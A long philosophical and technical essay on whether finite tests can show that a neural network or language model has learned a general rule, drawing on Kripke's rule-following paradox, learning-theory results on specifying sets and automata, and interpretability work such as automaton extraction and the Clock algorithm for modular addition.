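On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact about Jones that settles what he means. Other people can properly say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. A customer who asks a grocer for five red apples relies on this kind of agreement. If Jones started answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, people would correct him and eventually stop saying that he meant plus.

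Wright (1984) notes that this account needs a community to be in a better position than a person alone. Blackburn denies that it is. A community's dispositions are also finite, so its members could agree on every sum they will ever do, and their answers could still fit a function that differs from addition on sums they never do. The reply therefore doesn't defeat the sceptic on his own terms, but it describes how people settle what counts as a right answer.

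### The argument applied to language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, which learn how to use words from patterns in a large body of text. In their version, the training data takes the place of Jones's past sums. A model that succeeds out of distribution, on inputs unlike its training data, has passed another finite set of examples, which doesn't establish that it has acquired the rule for cases beyond them. They also suspect that many tests described as out of distribution use inputs quite close to the training data.

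Barman and colleagues consider the reply from dispositions and ask how anyone would know that a model has a plus disposition rather than a quus one. This is a question about evidence, whereas Kripke's sceptic allowed Jones all the evidence he liked and asked what the fact about his rule consisted in. Barman and colleagues insist that their problem is not the general problem of induction, but their conclusions about testing need only the claim that the evidence doesn't settle which rule a model has learned. This makes their conclusions easier to defend, because they don't have to show that there is no fact about what the model has learned.

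They also think that a community's practice helps people more than it helps models. Other speakers keep correcting a person, but a model is tested on a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. That is true during the test, although developers do retrain models after users find mistakes.

They propose testing two capacities that they think lead from examples to general rules. *Abstraction* means replacing particular values with variables. In one task, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the formula for her income, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for one purpose and 53 for another, and sells the rest for $17 each. The right answer is $3,485. *Recursion* means applying a fixed procedure repeatedly to its own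 output. The model receives a rule for adding two numbers column by column, and has to write down the digits and the carry at every step. The ten models they tested often reached right answers without getting the general formula or the steps right.

Kripke's argument applies to these tests too. Even when a model writes the correct formula, the tests show what it does with the minus sign for only finitely many numbers. The recursion test goes up to 35 digits, so a model that follows the procedure for 35 columns and then writes 5 would pass. Barman and colleagues accept a version of this point when they discuss training a model on the steps of a procedure. They grant that a finite set of worked steps still leaves open how the procedure continues.

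The tests are still more demanding, because a model that has stored answers, or that estimates them from similar problems, would probably fail to produce the formula. In the recursion test, a tester could also check every possible case of a single step, since each step of column addition combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. The tester would then only have to assume that the model does the same thing in the 36th column as in the first. In a written program, the loop in the code justifies that assumption, but for a trained network the justification has to come from something other than its answers.

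### Which claim an engineer has to answer

An engineer does not have to decide whether there is any fact about which rule a system is following. Once training has ended, a network that always gives its highest-scoring answer has one fixed output for each input it can accept, so the engineer can find out whether it answers 125 or 5 to 68 + 57 by running it. (If the network chooses among answers at random, the probabilities are fixed instead.) Kripke objected that machines can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. An engineer can accept this, because the specification records what the designer intended. The sceptic's further doubt about what makes the word "plus" in the specification mean plus applies equally to pocket calculators and to the engineer's own arithmetic, so it gives no reason to trust one system less than another.

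The claim about evidence needs an answer, because most sums that users enter will not have been in the test, and the engineer has to say why the system should get them right. The engineer needs a reason to think that training is unlikely to have produced a rival rule that fails on inputs that matter, but doesn't have to exclude every conceivable rival.

It seems reasonable to dismiss quus as a philosopher's invention for people, since nobody learns to add and then switches to 5 at 57, but for networks, a function that matches addition up to some length and then departs from it is an ordinary result of training. When Barman and colleagues trained models on addition, accuracy collapsed within a few digits of the longest numbers in the training data, though the models didn't all start answering 5. An engineer who wants to rule out such a function for lengths beyond the test has to know something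 about how the network learns or how it works inside.

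## The view that tests certify a rule only under assumptions about the learner

In learning theory, whether a finite test can prove that a system has a rule depends on the hypothesis class, the set of functions that the system could be computing. Passing the test proves that the system computes the intended rule if every other function in the class gets at least one of the test inputs wrong. If some other function also gets them all right, the system might be computing that one instead.

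Kripke's sceptic is therefore right that no record of answers singles out one function from all conceivable ones, but a record can single one out from a smaller set. To use this, a tester needs well-chosen inputs and a reason to think that the system's function belongs to that set. Mathematicians know a great deal about choosing the inputs, but finding such a reason is much harder when the system is a trained network.

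### Specifying sets

In *On Specifying Boolean Functions by Labelled Examples*, Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor (1995) call a set of inputs a *specifying set* for a function if no other function in the class matches it on all of them. Goldman and Kearns (1995) studied the same sets in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, where a teacher picks examples that only the intended function fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples the teacher needs for the function that is hardest to teach.

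In the threshold task, the border pair, 49 and 50, is a specifying set for the rule if the system uses some threshold. There are 102 threshold functions, counting the one that accepts everything and the one that accepts nothing. Two examples are enough to specify any of them, so the teaching dimension is 2.

Now suppose the system either follows the rule everywhere or gives a wrong answer on exactly one number. This class also has 102 functions, but a system with one wrong answer passes any set of tests that omits that number. The tester has to try all 101 numbers to be sure, so the teaching dimension is 101. The number of tests needed therefore depends less on how many alternatives there are than on where they differ from the rule.

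### When border inputs are enough

Border inputs form a specifying set when any function in the class that matches the rule on those inputs also matches it everywhere else. This is true for thresholds. If the system might instead accept any unbroken range of numbers, the border pair is not enough, because a system that accepts only 50 to 60 also passes. Adding the extreme input 100 makes the test sufficient, since an unbroken range that contains 50 and 100 must contain everything between them.

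Goldman and Kearns worked out how many tests are needed when a rule sets limits on several measurements. Suppose a machine should accept parcels that are 10 to 50 cm long and 5 to 30 cm wide, in whole centimetres, and we know that it applies some minimum and maximum to each measurement. Six parcels are enough to check it. It should accept the smallest permitted parcel, 10 by 5, and the largest, 50 by 30, and reject four parcels that are each one centimetre over or under a single limit: 9 by 5, 10 by 4, 51 by 30 and 50 by 31. With *d* measurements it takes 2*d* + 2 tests, so a machine that takes ten measurements needs 22.

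Anthony and colleagues studied systems that take a weighted vote. Each switch has a weight, which may be negative, and the system accepts if the weights of the switches that are on add up to at least some threshold. To check for the rule "accept only if all 20 switches are on", the tester tries the setting with every switch on and the 20 settings with one switch off. If the system accepts the first and rejects the others, turning off any switch must lower the total, so every weight is positive. Turning off more switches can only lower the total further, so these 21 tests determine the system's output on all 1,048,576 settings.

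Every rule in this class needs at least *n* + 1 tests, and some need far more. The rule "reject every setting", which has no border to test, needs all 1,048,576, because for any one setting there are weights that accept it and reject the rest.

White, Cohen and Zeil attached conditions to border testing of written programs, such as straight borders and no missing comparisons. These conditions also limit the class of possible programs, and a tester who can read the program can often check whether they hold.

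### Two automata must disagree early or not at all

A finite test can be conclusive if the system is a finite automaton with a known limit on its number of states, even though strings can be any length and nobody can test them all. Suppose an automaton with *m* states recognises the intended language and the system is an automaton with *n* states. If the two ever disagree, they disagree on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols. The proof uses a method that goes back to Edward Moore's work on sequential machines in the 1950s.

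We first sort the states of both machines together into two groups, according to whether the machine accepts or rejects a string that ends there. If all the states fall into one group, the machines give the same answer to every string. Otherwise, in each round we split any group in which the same symbol takes two states to different groups. After *k* rounds, states that are still together lead to the same answer for every continuation of up to *k* symbols.

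The process ends when a round splits no group, because each round depends only on the groups left by the previous one. It starts with two groups and can end with at most *m* + *n*, so at most *m* + *n* − 2 rounds can make a split. If the two starting states are in different groups by then, some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols gets different answers from the two machines. Otherwise, the machines agree on strings of every length.

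For two 10-state machines, the limit is 18 symbols. A computer can quickly try all 524,287 binary strings of up to that length, counting the empty one.

The limit on states matters because an automaton has to use states to count. A 10-state machine can reject every string of up to eight symbols and accept every longer one. It first differs from a one-state machine that rejects everything at length 9, which is exactly 1 + 10 − 2. A machine that departs from a rule only on long strings, much as quus departs from addition only for large numbers, therefore needs many states. To match a 10-state rule on every string of up to 1,000 symbols and depart from it later, a machine needs at least 993 states.

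Trying every string is also wasteful. Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) found a much smaller set of tests for *conformance testing*, which checks whether a device matches a given state machine. The tester picks one string that leads to each state of the intended machine, extends it by each possible symbol, and then adds short endings that tell the states apart. A 10-state machine with two symbols needs at most 21 beginnings and nine endings, or 189 strings, none of which has to be longer than 18 symbols. These tests are conclusive only if the device has no more than ten states, and each further state it might have roughly doubles the number of strings needed.

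If MLRegTest included every string up to its 50-symbol limit, it could distinguish any two machines with a combined total of at most 52 states.

### Grammars and transformer-like programs

A similar calculation shows how long training examples must be. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) consider a learner that receives the right answer for every binary string up to some length and picks the simplest function that fits. The learner is certain to be right about all longer strings if the training strings are long enough that any two different functions in the class disagree on at least one of them. With shorter strings, two functions could fit the same data, and no learner could tell which was correct. For automata with up to *n* states, the required length is at most 2*n* − 2, which is the *m* + *n* − 2 bound for two machines of equal size.

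E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner of this kind eventually settles on the correct function in any class that a program can list. But the learner may never be able to tell that it has done so. For example, if the class contains every finite list of accepted strings, another list always fits the tests just as well but also accepts a string longer than any tested. Chen and colleagues show that the learner can announce a correct answer with certainty only if some finite set of data rules out every other function. An upper limit on the rule's complexity can make this possible, but only if a program can decide whether any two descriptions in the class stand for the same function.

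Context-free grammars describe languages with nesting, such as balanced brackets. There are only finitely many grammars of each size, so testing every string up to some length would distinguish any two that generate different languages. But no program can compute that length from the size. If one could, we could decide whether two grammars generate the same language by comparing them on every string up to that length, and computer scientists proved in the 1970s or earlier that no program can decide this.

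But a deterministic pushdown automaton, which reads a string once and uses a stack as its memory, can recognise balanced brackets. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that a program can decide whether two such machines are equivalent, so a computable bound does exist for this narrower class. Knowing that some grammar describes a bracket-matching system's behaviour is therefore not enough for a tester to certify it.

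Chen and colleagues' main results are about C-RASP, a small programming language for counting and comparing that can express every function a finite-precision transformer can compute. Their simplest programs accept a string if *a* times the number of 1s is greater than *b* times the length plus *d*, where *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers of size at most *T*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0, the program accepts strings in which more than half the symbols are 1s. Strings of length proportional to *T*² are enough to tell any two of these programs apart.

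The second family has two layers. At each position in the string, each of *K* heads checks whether the share of 1s so far is above some fraction. The program then takes a weighted vote based on how often each head's check came out true. For this family, the bound is a power of *T* whose exponent grows in proportion to *K*. Chen and colleagues have not proved that such long strings are necessary, but they suspect that the length must grow in roughly this way.

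These bounds are far from giving a practical test. Language models have many more than two layers, and trying every binary string of up to 50 symbols would take more than two quadrillion tests. The learner is also idealised, because real networks adjust their weights gradually and have no step that searches for the simplest function.

### Near-agreement from random inputs

A tester can also drop the assumption about the class by accepting approximate agreement. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) did this for linear functions in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. For strings of bits, a linear function is 1 if the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. Any such function satisfies *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*), where we add bit by bit and count 1 + 1 as 0. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, gets the system's answers for *x*,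 *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks whether the equation holds.

Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues showed in 1996 that if a function differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, it fails each check with probability at least ε. If that fraction is 1%, the function passes 300 independent checks with probability at most 0.99^300, or about 5%, regardless of the length of the strings.

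This works for any function, as long as the system always gives the same answer to the same input. But the conclusion is weaker than the one a specifying set would give. The system probably agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs, and the tester still has to compare that function with the intended one. There are about a billion strings of 30 bits, so the system could be wrong on ten million of them. These errors could include every extreme input, such as the string of thirty 1s.

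The self-correction technique that Talwar used against memorised answers can fix such errors. To find the answer for *x*, the tester picks a random string *r* and adds the system's answers for *x* + *r* and *r*. Each of these inputs is a random string, even if *x* is an edge case. If the system is wrong on 1% of inputs, the sum is right at least 98% of the time, and taking a majority over several choices of *r* makes it more reliable. A tester can thus get the right answer to an edge case from a system that fails on it. This works only if the rule satisfies a suitable equation, and many rules don't.

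### Preferences that training might supply

For exact agreement, the tester still needs a class. A network's design determines one, the set of all functions the network could compute under some setting of its weights. This class is usually much too large. For example, a recurrent network that carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each from one symbol to the next can be in at most 2^3,200 different states, so it is a finite automaton and the *m* + *n* − 2 bound applies to it. But under that bound, the network could still follow a rule perfectly on all inputs up to a length that is itself a 964-digit number, and then depart from it.

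A more useful assumption has to come from what training tends to produce. In a March 2026 preprint, Aaronson and colleagues suggest that learners should prefer *sparse* functions, which depend on only a few features of the input. They apply this to Goodman's puzzle by giving the learner two features, the time and the kind of stone. "Emeralds are green" depends only on the kind of stone, but "emeralds are grue" depends on both features, so a learner limited to one feature can't choose it.

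Their theorem concerns inputs from a new source. Suppose that the true rule and the learned function each depend on at most *k* of *n* features, and that all the features used by either one have the same joint distribution in the training source and the new source. Everything else about the inputs can change arbitrarily. Then, with enough training examples, any such function that fits them all will be wrong on at most a share ε of the new inputs. The number of examples needed depends on *n* only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand features to a million doubles just one term in the formula.

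The condition includes the features that the learned function uses, and nobody can tell from its answers which features those are. In the cats and dogs example, a network that uses the red pixel loses the guarantee if that pixel changes. The theorem is also little help with longer inputs. Addition depends on every digit, so a longer sum changes features that matter. A more general version of the theorem tolerates some change in those features, but not if a substantial share of the new inputs has combinations of them that never occurred in training. The theorem also assumes that the network is biased toward sparse functions and does not show that networks are.

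Some models tend to learn a different kind of simple function. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, wrote functions of yes-or-no inputs as polynomials, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The degree of a term is the number of inputs it multiplies together. When several functions fit the training data, three simple types of model provably learn the one with the least weight on high-degree terms. Experiments with one type of transformer showed the same tendency, although it weakened under some training conditions.

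This preference can lead a learner to the wrong rule, as a majority vote among three people shows. The majority is (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)/2, which has degree 3. Suppose the first two people never both vote no in the training data, so the learner sees only six of the eight possible combinations of votes. The function (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)/2 matches the majority on all six and has degree 2, so the learner should prefer it. But if the first two people vote no and the third votes yes, this function gives +1, which is wrong. The assumption about the learner is accurate in this case, and we can use it both to expect the wrong rule and to choose which inputs to test.

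### When the shortest rule is the shortcut

Yang, Li and colleagues argue in a September 2026 preprint, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, that a preference for short descriptions can also lead a learner away from the intended rule. Their example is a rule that accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Of the 31 binary strings with up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing those two may take fewer words than stating the general rule, so a learner that picks the shortest description could end up with the list. It would then classify all 31 strings correctly but wrongly reject 000111.

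A short description is still evidence that a function will be accurate on inputs from the training source. If a function can be described in 1,000 bits and fits 100,000 random examples from that source, then with 99% confidence it is wrong on at most 0.7% of new inputs from the same source. But this guarantee applies equally to a shortcut and to the general rule, so a tester can't use it to predict how the function will behave on inputs from other sources.

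Yang and colleagues tested this with small transformers that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and kept only the last digit, here 7. One model was given all the working so far, while the other, a *recursive model*, was given only its current subproblem and passed the answer back. In one training set, the researchers made a value deep in the working always equal the final answer. Both models then scored 100% on new expressions of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link, the model given all the working scored 7.0% and answered with the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model scored 87.3%.

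Across six such shortcuts, the model with the full view followed the shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases, while the recursive model's accuracy never fell below 86%. The models also differed when no shortcut was planted. After training on workings of up to 595 tokens (the units of text a model reads), the model with the full view scored 24.5% on workings 25% to 50% longer than that, and the recursive model scored 99.3%.

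A tester can tell from a model's design, without running any tests, that it cannot copy a value it has no access to. This is a firmer reason for narrowing the hypothesis class than a general preference for simplicity, but it covers only subproblems like those in the training data. The recursive model did worst on the longest workings, scoring 76.4%, and some of the subproblems in them were longer than any in its training data.

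### Learners that cannot read a position

The preprint *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) further restricts what the learner can use. It distinguishes two kinds of information. A *coordinate* is a quantity that takes new values as the input gets longer, such as a position or a count. A *coincidence* is whether two things are the same, which has only two possible answers at any length.

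The first half of their main theorem gives a general method for constructing functions like quus. If a learner reads a coordinate, then for any training length there is a twin that behaves identically on all the training inputs and differently on some longer input. The method changes the answers only where the coordinate has a value that never came up in training.

The second half gives conditions under which this can't happen. Suppose the learner's decisions depend only on coincidences, the present symbol, its internal state and its records, with the states and records each drawn from a finite set. It can then meet only finitely many situations, and it could be following only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule fails on some input of finite length. Any such learner that is right on every input up to the greatest of these lengths is right on every input that its memory can hold.

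Reversing a string is a simple case. A learner could store each symbol under its position, but if training stopped at position 40, position 41 would be new to it. He and Wu's learner instead moves a counter up as it reads the string and down as it outputs the reversal. At each step, it looks up the symbol it recorded when the counter was last at the same value. It never uses the value itself. It encounters only eight situations, all of them by the time it has reversed strings of two symbols.

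The theorem proves that a sufficient test length exists for the whole class, but doesn't show how to find that length. With unlimited counters, these machines can do anything that a Turing machine with several tapes can do while reading one symbol per step, so no program can decide in general whether two of them agree on every input. It follows from Chen and colleagues' result that no program can compute a sufficient test length from the size of the machine.

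He and Wu trained their machines on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on 32 random strings at every length from 41 to 500. Of the 30 training runs that mastered the short strings, 27 averaged at least 99% accuracy on the long ones. So did 12 of 19 LSTM runs, all on tasks that need only a fixed number of states, but none of 19 transformer runs did. Machines trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols could reverse a million symbols without error once the researchers gave them larger counters.

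The researchers built the counters and the memory lookup into the machine and trained only the part that controls them. The results are therefore evidence that a suitable class can be built, but not that ordinary training would find it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained machines either, because their internal state is made of continuous numbers that training only pushes towards a few separate values. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, some machines had learned a function that matched addition on those sums but not on longer ones. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated the problem.

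### Why tests cannot establish the class

The main objection to this view is that each of these guarantees assumes the system belongs to some class, and tests alone can't prove that assumption, though they can disprove it. Unless a specifying set includes every possible input, some function outside the assumed class also passes it and gives a wrong answer elsewhere.

Examining many networks trained in the same way gives reasonable evidence of what the training method produces if the networks turn out alike. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT did not, so a developer who had examined a few of them could not have safely assumed that the next one would be similar.

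Researchers can also test the assumption more directly. He and Wu gave some of their machines the number of the current step as an extra input. To find out which machines relied on it, they added up to 460 to the step number on strings of 31 to 40 symbols, so that a short string carried the step numbers of a long one. Machines trained on modular arithmetic changed 33% to 55% of their answers, and they scored 29% to 67% on strings of 500 symbols. Machines trained to reverse or duplicate strings, or to operate a stack, changed at most 0.05% of their answers and made no errors at length 500. Changing the step numbers on short strings was therefore enough to predict which machines would fail on long ones.

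The researchers could do this because they had supplied the step number and knew where to change it. An ordinary network can compute a position or a count from its input and store it in a form that nobody chose. To find out whether it has done so, and whether its answers depend on the result, a tester has to examine the network's internal activity or prove something about its weights.

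## The view that the rule must be found inside the system

On this view, a system has a rule only if it works out its answers by a general procedure. A program that looks up its 101 answers to the threshold task in a table would not have the rule, although people who judge by behaviour would say it does. Supporters of the view don't think any number of right answers can show how a system produces them.

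### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument for looking inside comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person types. He pointed out that the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In principle, a large team of programmers could write out every conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible and store them all in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

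This machine would reply sensibly to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are excellent, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

Block thinks that Martians who behaved like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently, but he denies that just any process would do. By the same reasoning, the Clock and Pizza networks could both have the rule for modular addition, while a stored list of sums would not.

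One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since by Block's own rough estimate it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid such enormous searches, they have accepted that the internal process matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument for a different reason, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

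The size of the table matters more to someone testing a network, because a network can't store a complete table for a large enough domain. It could still store the well-known edge cases and use an unreliable method for the rest. Such a network would get some answers wrong, so even someone who judges only by behaviour would deny that it has the rule, if they knew about the errors. A tester can therefore look inside a network to get evidence about inputs that nobody has tried, without taking Block's side.

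### Recovering an automaton from answers

The most direct way to obtain a rule from a system is to reconstruct an automaton that gives the same answers. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) does this with two kinds of question: whether a particular string belongs to the language (a *membership query*), and whether a proposed automaton is right about every string (an *equivalence query*). If the automaton is wrong about any string, the reply includes one such string, called a *counterexample*.

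L* relies on the theorem, described in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), that two beginnings of a string can share a state if they get the same answer however the string continues. Nobody can try every continuation, so L* starts with a very short list of them and extends it when a counterexample shows that the list is too short.

Suppose the hidden rule is "contains aa" and the alphabet is just a and b. L* first asks about the empty string, "a" and "b". The answer is "reject" each time, so it proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything. The reply is the counterexample "aa". The proposed automaton treated "a" like the empty string, but adding another "a" to each of them gives different answers. L* therefore adds "a" to its list of continuations and asks enough further questions to complete this table:

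| Beginning | On its own | Followed by "a" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| b | reject | reject |
| aa | accept | accept |
| ab | reject | reject |
| aaa | accept | accept |
| aab | accept | accept |

The rows show three patterns, and each becomes a state. In one state the automaton has made no progress, in another it has just read a single "a", and in the last it has found "aa". The table also gives the transitions between them. For example, the row for "ab" matches the row for the empty string, so reading "b" after a single "a" returns the automaton to the start state. L* proposes this three-state automaton, which is correct. In total, it used 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

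Angluin proved that L* always finds the smallest correct automaton. According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), it runs in time polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. But L* needs someone to answer its equivalence queries. If the hidden rule is whatever a trained network has learned, answering one means determining whether the network follows a given rule on every input, which is the question the tester started with.

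### Errors in networks with perfect scores

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found an approximate way to answer equivalence queries for recurrent networks. They divided the possible contents of the network's memory into regions, starting with just one, and treated each region as a state of a second automaton. Their program explores this automaton alongside the one from L*, and when one accepts a string that the other rejects, the program runs the network on that string. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, the program splits one of them. It stops when the two automata are equivalent or time runs out.

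The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. For networks trained on random ten-state languages, the extracted automata matched the networks' answers on more than 99% of strings, even strings 1,000 symbols long.

The method also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the researchers found that it accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @ sign. A GRU trained on balanced parentheses had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings, but the method found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Random sampling for up to 400 seconds found no errors in either network.

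Anyone can confirm these errors by running the network, so they are not evidence that behaviour is a poor guide. The internal states only helped the researchers decide which strings to try. The result is harder to interpret when the method finds no error. Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree with each other without matching the network. In one of 54 further experiments, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly.

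Sometimes there is no compact rule to extract. After running for three minutes on the email network, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose answers on the training strings were little better than random guesses. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### Extraction from transformers

Transformers can look back at all the earlier symbols, so they have no single memory that sums up everything they have read. This makes it less natural to describe them as automata. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) mentions 2024 work that treated transformers as black boxes, approximated their behaviour with a continuous-state automaton, and then converted that into a finite automaton.

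*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal way to turn a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, into a *weighted automaton*. This kind of automaton assigns each string a number, such as a probability, instead of accepting or rejecting it. But the paper describes a computational barrier with realistic vocabularies, so the result is not yet a practical way to check a language model.

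Programs may be a better fit. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and researchers already knew how to compile RASP programs into transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for converting transformers back into RASP programs. The method often recovered a short, readable program from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages. In particular, it found simple programs inside transformers that gave correct answers on inputs longer than their training examples. This fits an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve.

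### Addition with sines and cosines

Researchers can also try to work out a network's steps from its weights and internal activity, which they call *reverse engineering*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after the sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

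The network uses the Clock algorithm. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. It combines them using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
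3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. If we add all five scores with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and that wrong answer gets about 1.4.

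Knowing the algorithm also changes which inputs count as edge cases. Someone testing addition modulo 113 would probably try 56 + 56, which gives 112, and 56 + 57, which wraps around to 0. A program that adds normally and subtracts 113 when the sum is too large could easily go wrong there. But on a circle, 112 and 0 are neighbours like any other consecutive numbers, and the network has no separate step for wrapping around, so passing this test is no more impressive than getting any other sum right.

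Nanda and colleagues checked their account in several ways. The five-frequency formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 each closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When they replaced the activity of all 433 with those formulas, accuracy did not change and the *loss*, a measure of error that takes confidence into account, rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

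They could also follow the algorithm as it developed. The network memorised its training pairs first, and by about 1,400 passes through the data it had begun to form the general method. Its loss on new pairs stayed high until about 9,400 passes, then fell suddenly as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network shortly before the drop would have seen little sign of the general method, although most of it was already there.

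Researchers can also miss a rule by looking for it in the wrong terms, so failing to find one inside a network is weak evidence that it has none. When earlier researchers studied networks that multiply modulo a prime, the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do so because the researchers had analyzed them with waves suited to addition. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 51. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by the same kind of circular addition.

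### Two text-to-SQL models

Some researchers want to make internal checks a routine part of evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy*, a March 2026 position paper by Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, proposes that evaluators write down what any correct method for a task must do, and then check whether a model's internal activity fits those requirements. The proposal covers only tasks with a clear intended algorithm, not open-ended ones such as creative writing.

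Their example is translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. To do this properly, a model has to consult the *schema*, which lists the names of the tables and columns. One request asks for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", but the schema calls the column "website" and the table "backup". The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, one with the schemas and one without. The copy trained without schemas could only learn which names usually go with which requests, yet it got 93.5% of table and column names right on new requests, compared with 99.1% for the other copy.

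The researchers then used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

- Changing the word altered the model's preference between the right and wrong names by more than a set amount.
- Copying the internal activity at that word from the original prompt into the run with the altered prompt, at a single layer, reversed at least 90% of the change.
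- The layer that most often had this effect across all the pairs also had it for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs and the other model passed on 59. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their method reveals a difference that accuracy does not, because the gap in pass rates is 17 percentage points, while the gap in how often the models get names right is only about 6.

This is not convincing, because other results in the same paper separate the models at least as well. When the researchers counted only fully correct queries, the model trained with schemas scored 94.0% and the other scored 72.1%, a gap of 22 points. When they gave both models the schema, the one trained without it scored only 10.4%, though the unfamiliar prompt format may explain some of that drop. That model's 59% pass rate is also a problem for the method, because a model that never saw a schema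 in training had no chance to learn to consult one and should almost always fail a good test of that ability. With pass rates of 76% and 59%, one pass multiplies the odds that a model is the one trained with schemas by only about 1.3.

The case shows that accuracy on names alone was a misleading measure, but not that looking inside the model works better than a well-chosen behavioural test, such as changing a column's name in the schema and checking whether the model's query changes too. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanisms are already known, and that copying activity between runs can put a model into unusual states.

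### Whether the extracted rule is the network's own

The main objection to all these methods is that an extracted rule describes a simplified copy of the network. Someone still has to show that the copy and the network agree. Comparing their answers on a sample of inputs leaves the original problem unsolved, because the two could still differ on other inputs.

Even the account of modular addition only approximates the network. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with their five-frequency formula, the loss fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The formula therefore captures the part of the computation that works well, but the network also does something the formula leaves out. The omission is harmless here because a computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs. With 20-digit numbers, nobody could check that the omitted part never changes an answer.

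One can reply that these comparisons are more demanding than ordinary tests. For each pair of inputs, the formula has to match the network's scores for all 113 possible answers, and related formulas have to match hundreds of neurons. A network that reached the right answers in some other way would be very unlikely to fit all these formulas, so *q*, in the terms used for severe tests, is very small. Such a close fit is good evidence that the network contains the algorithm.

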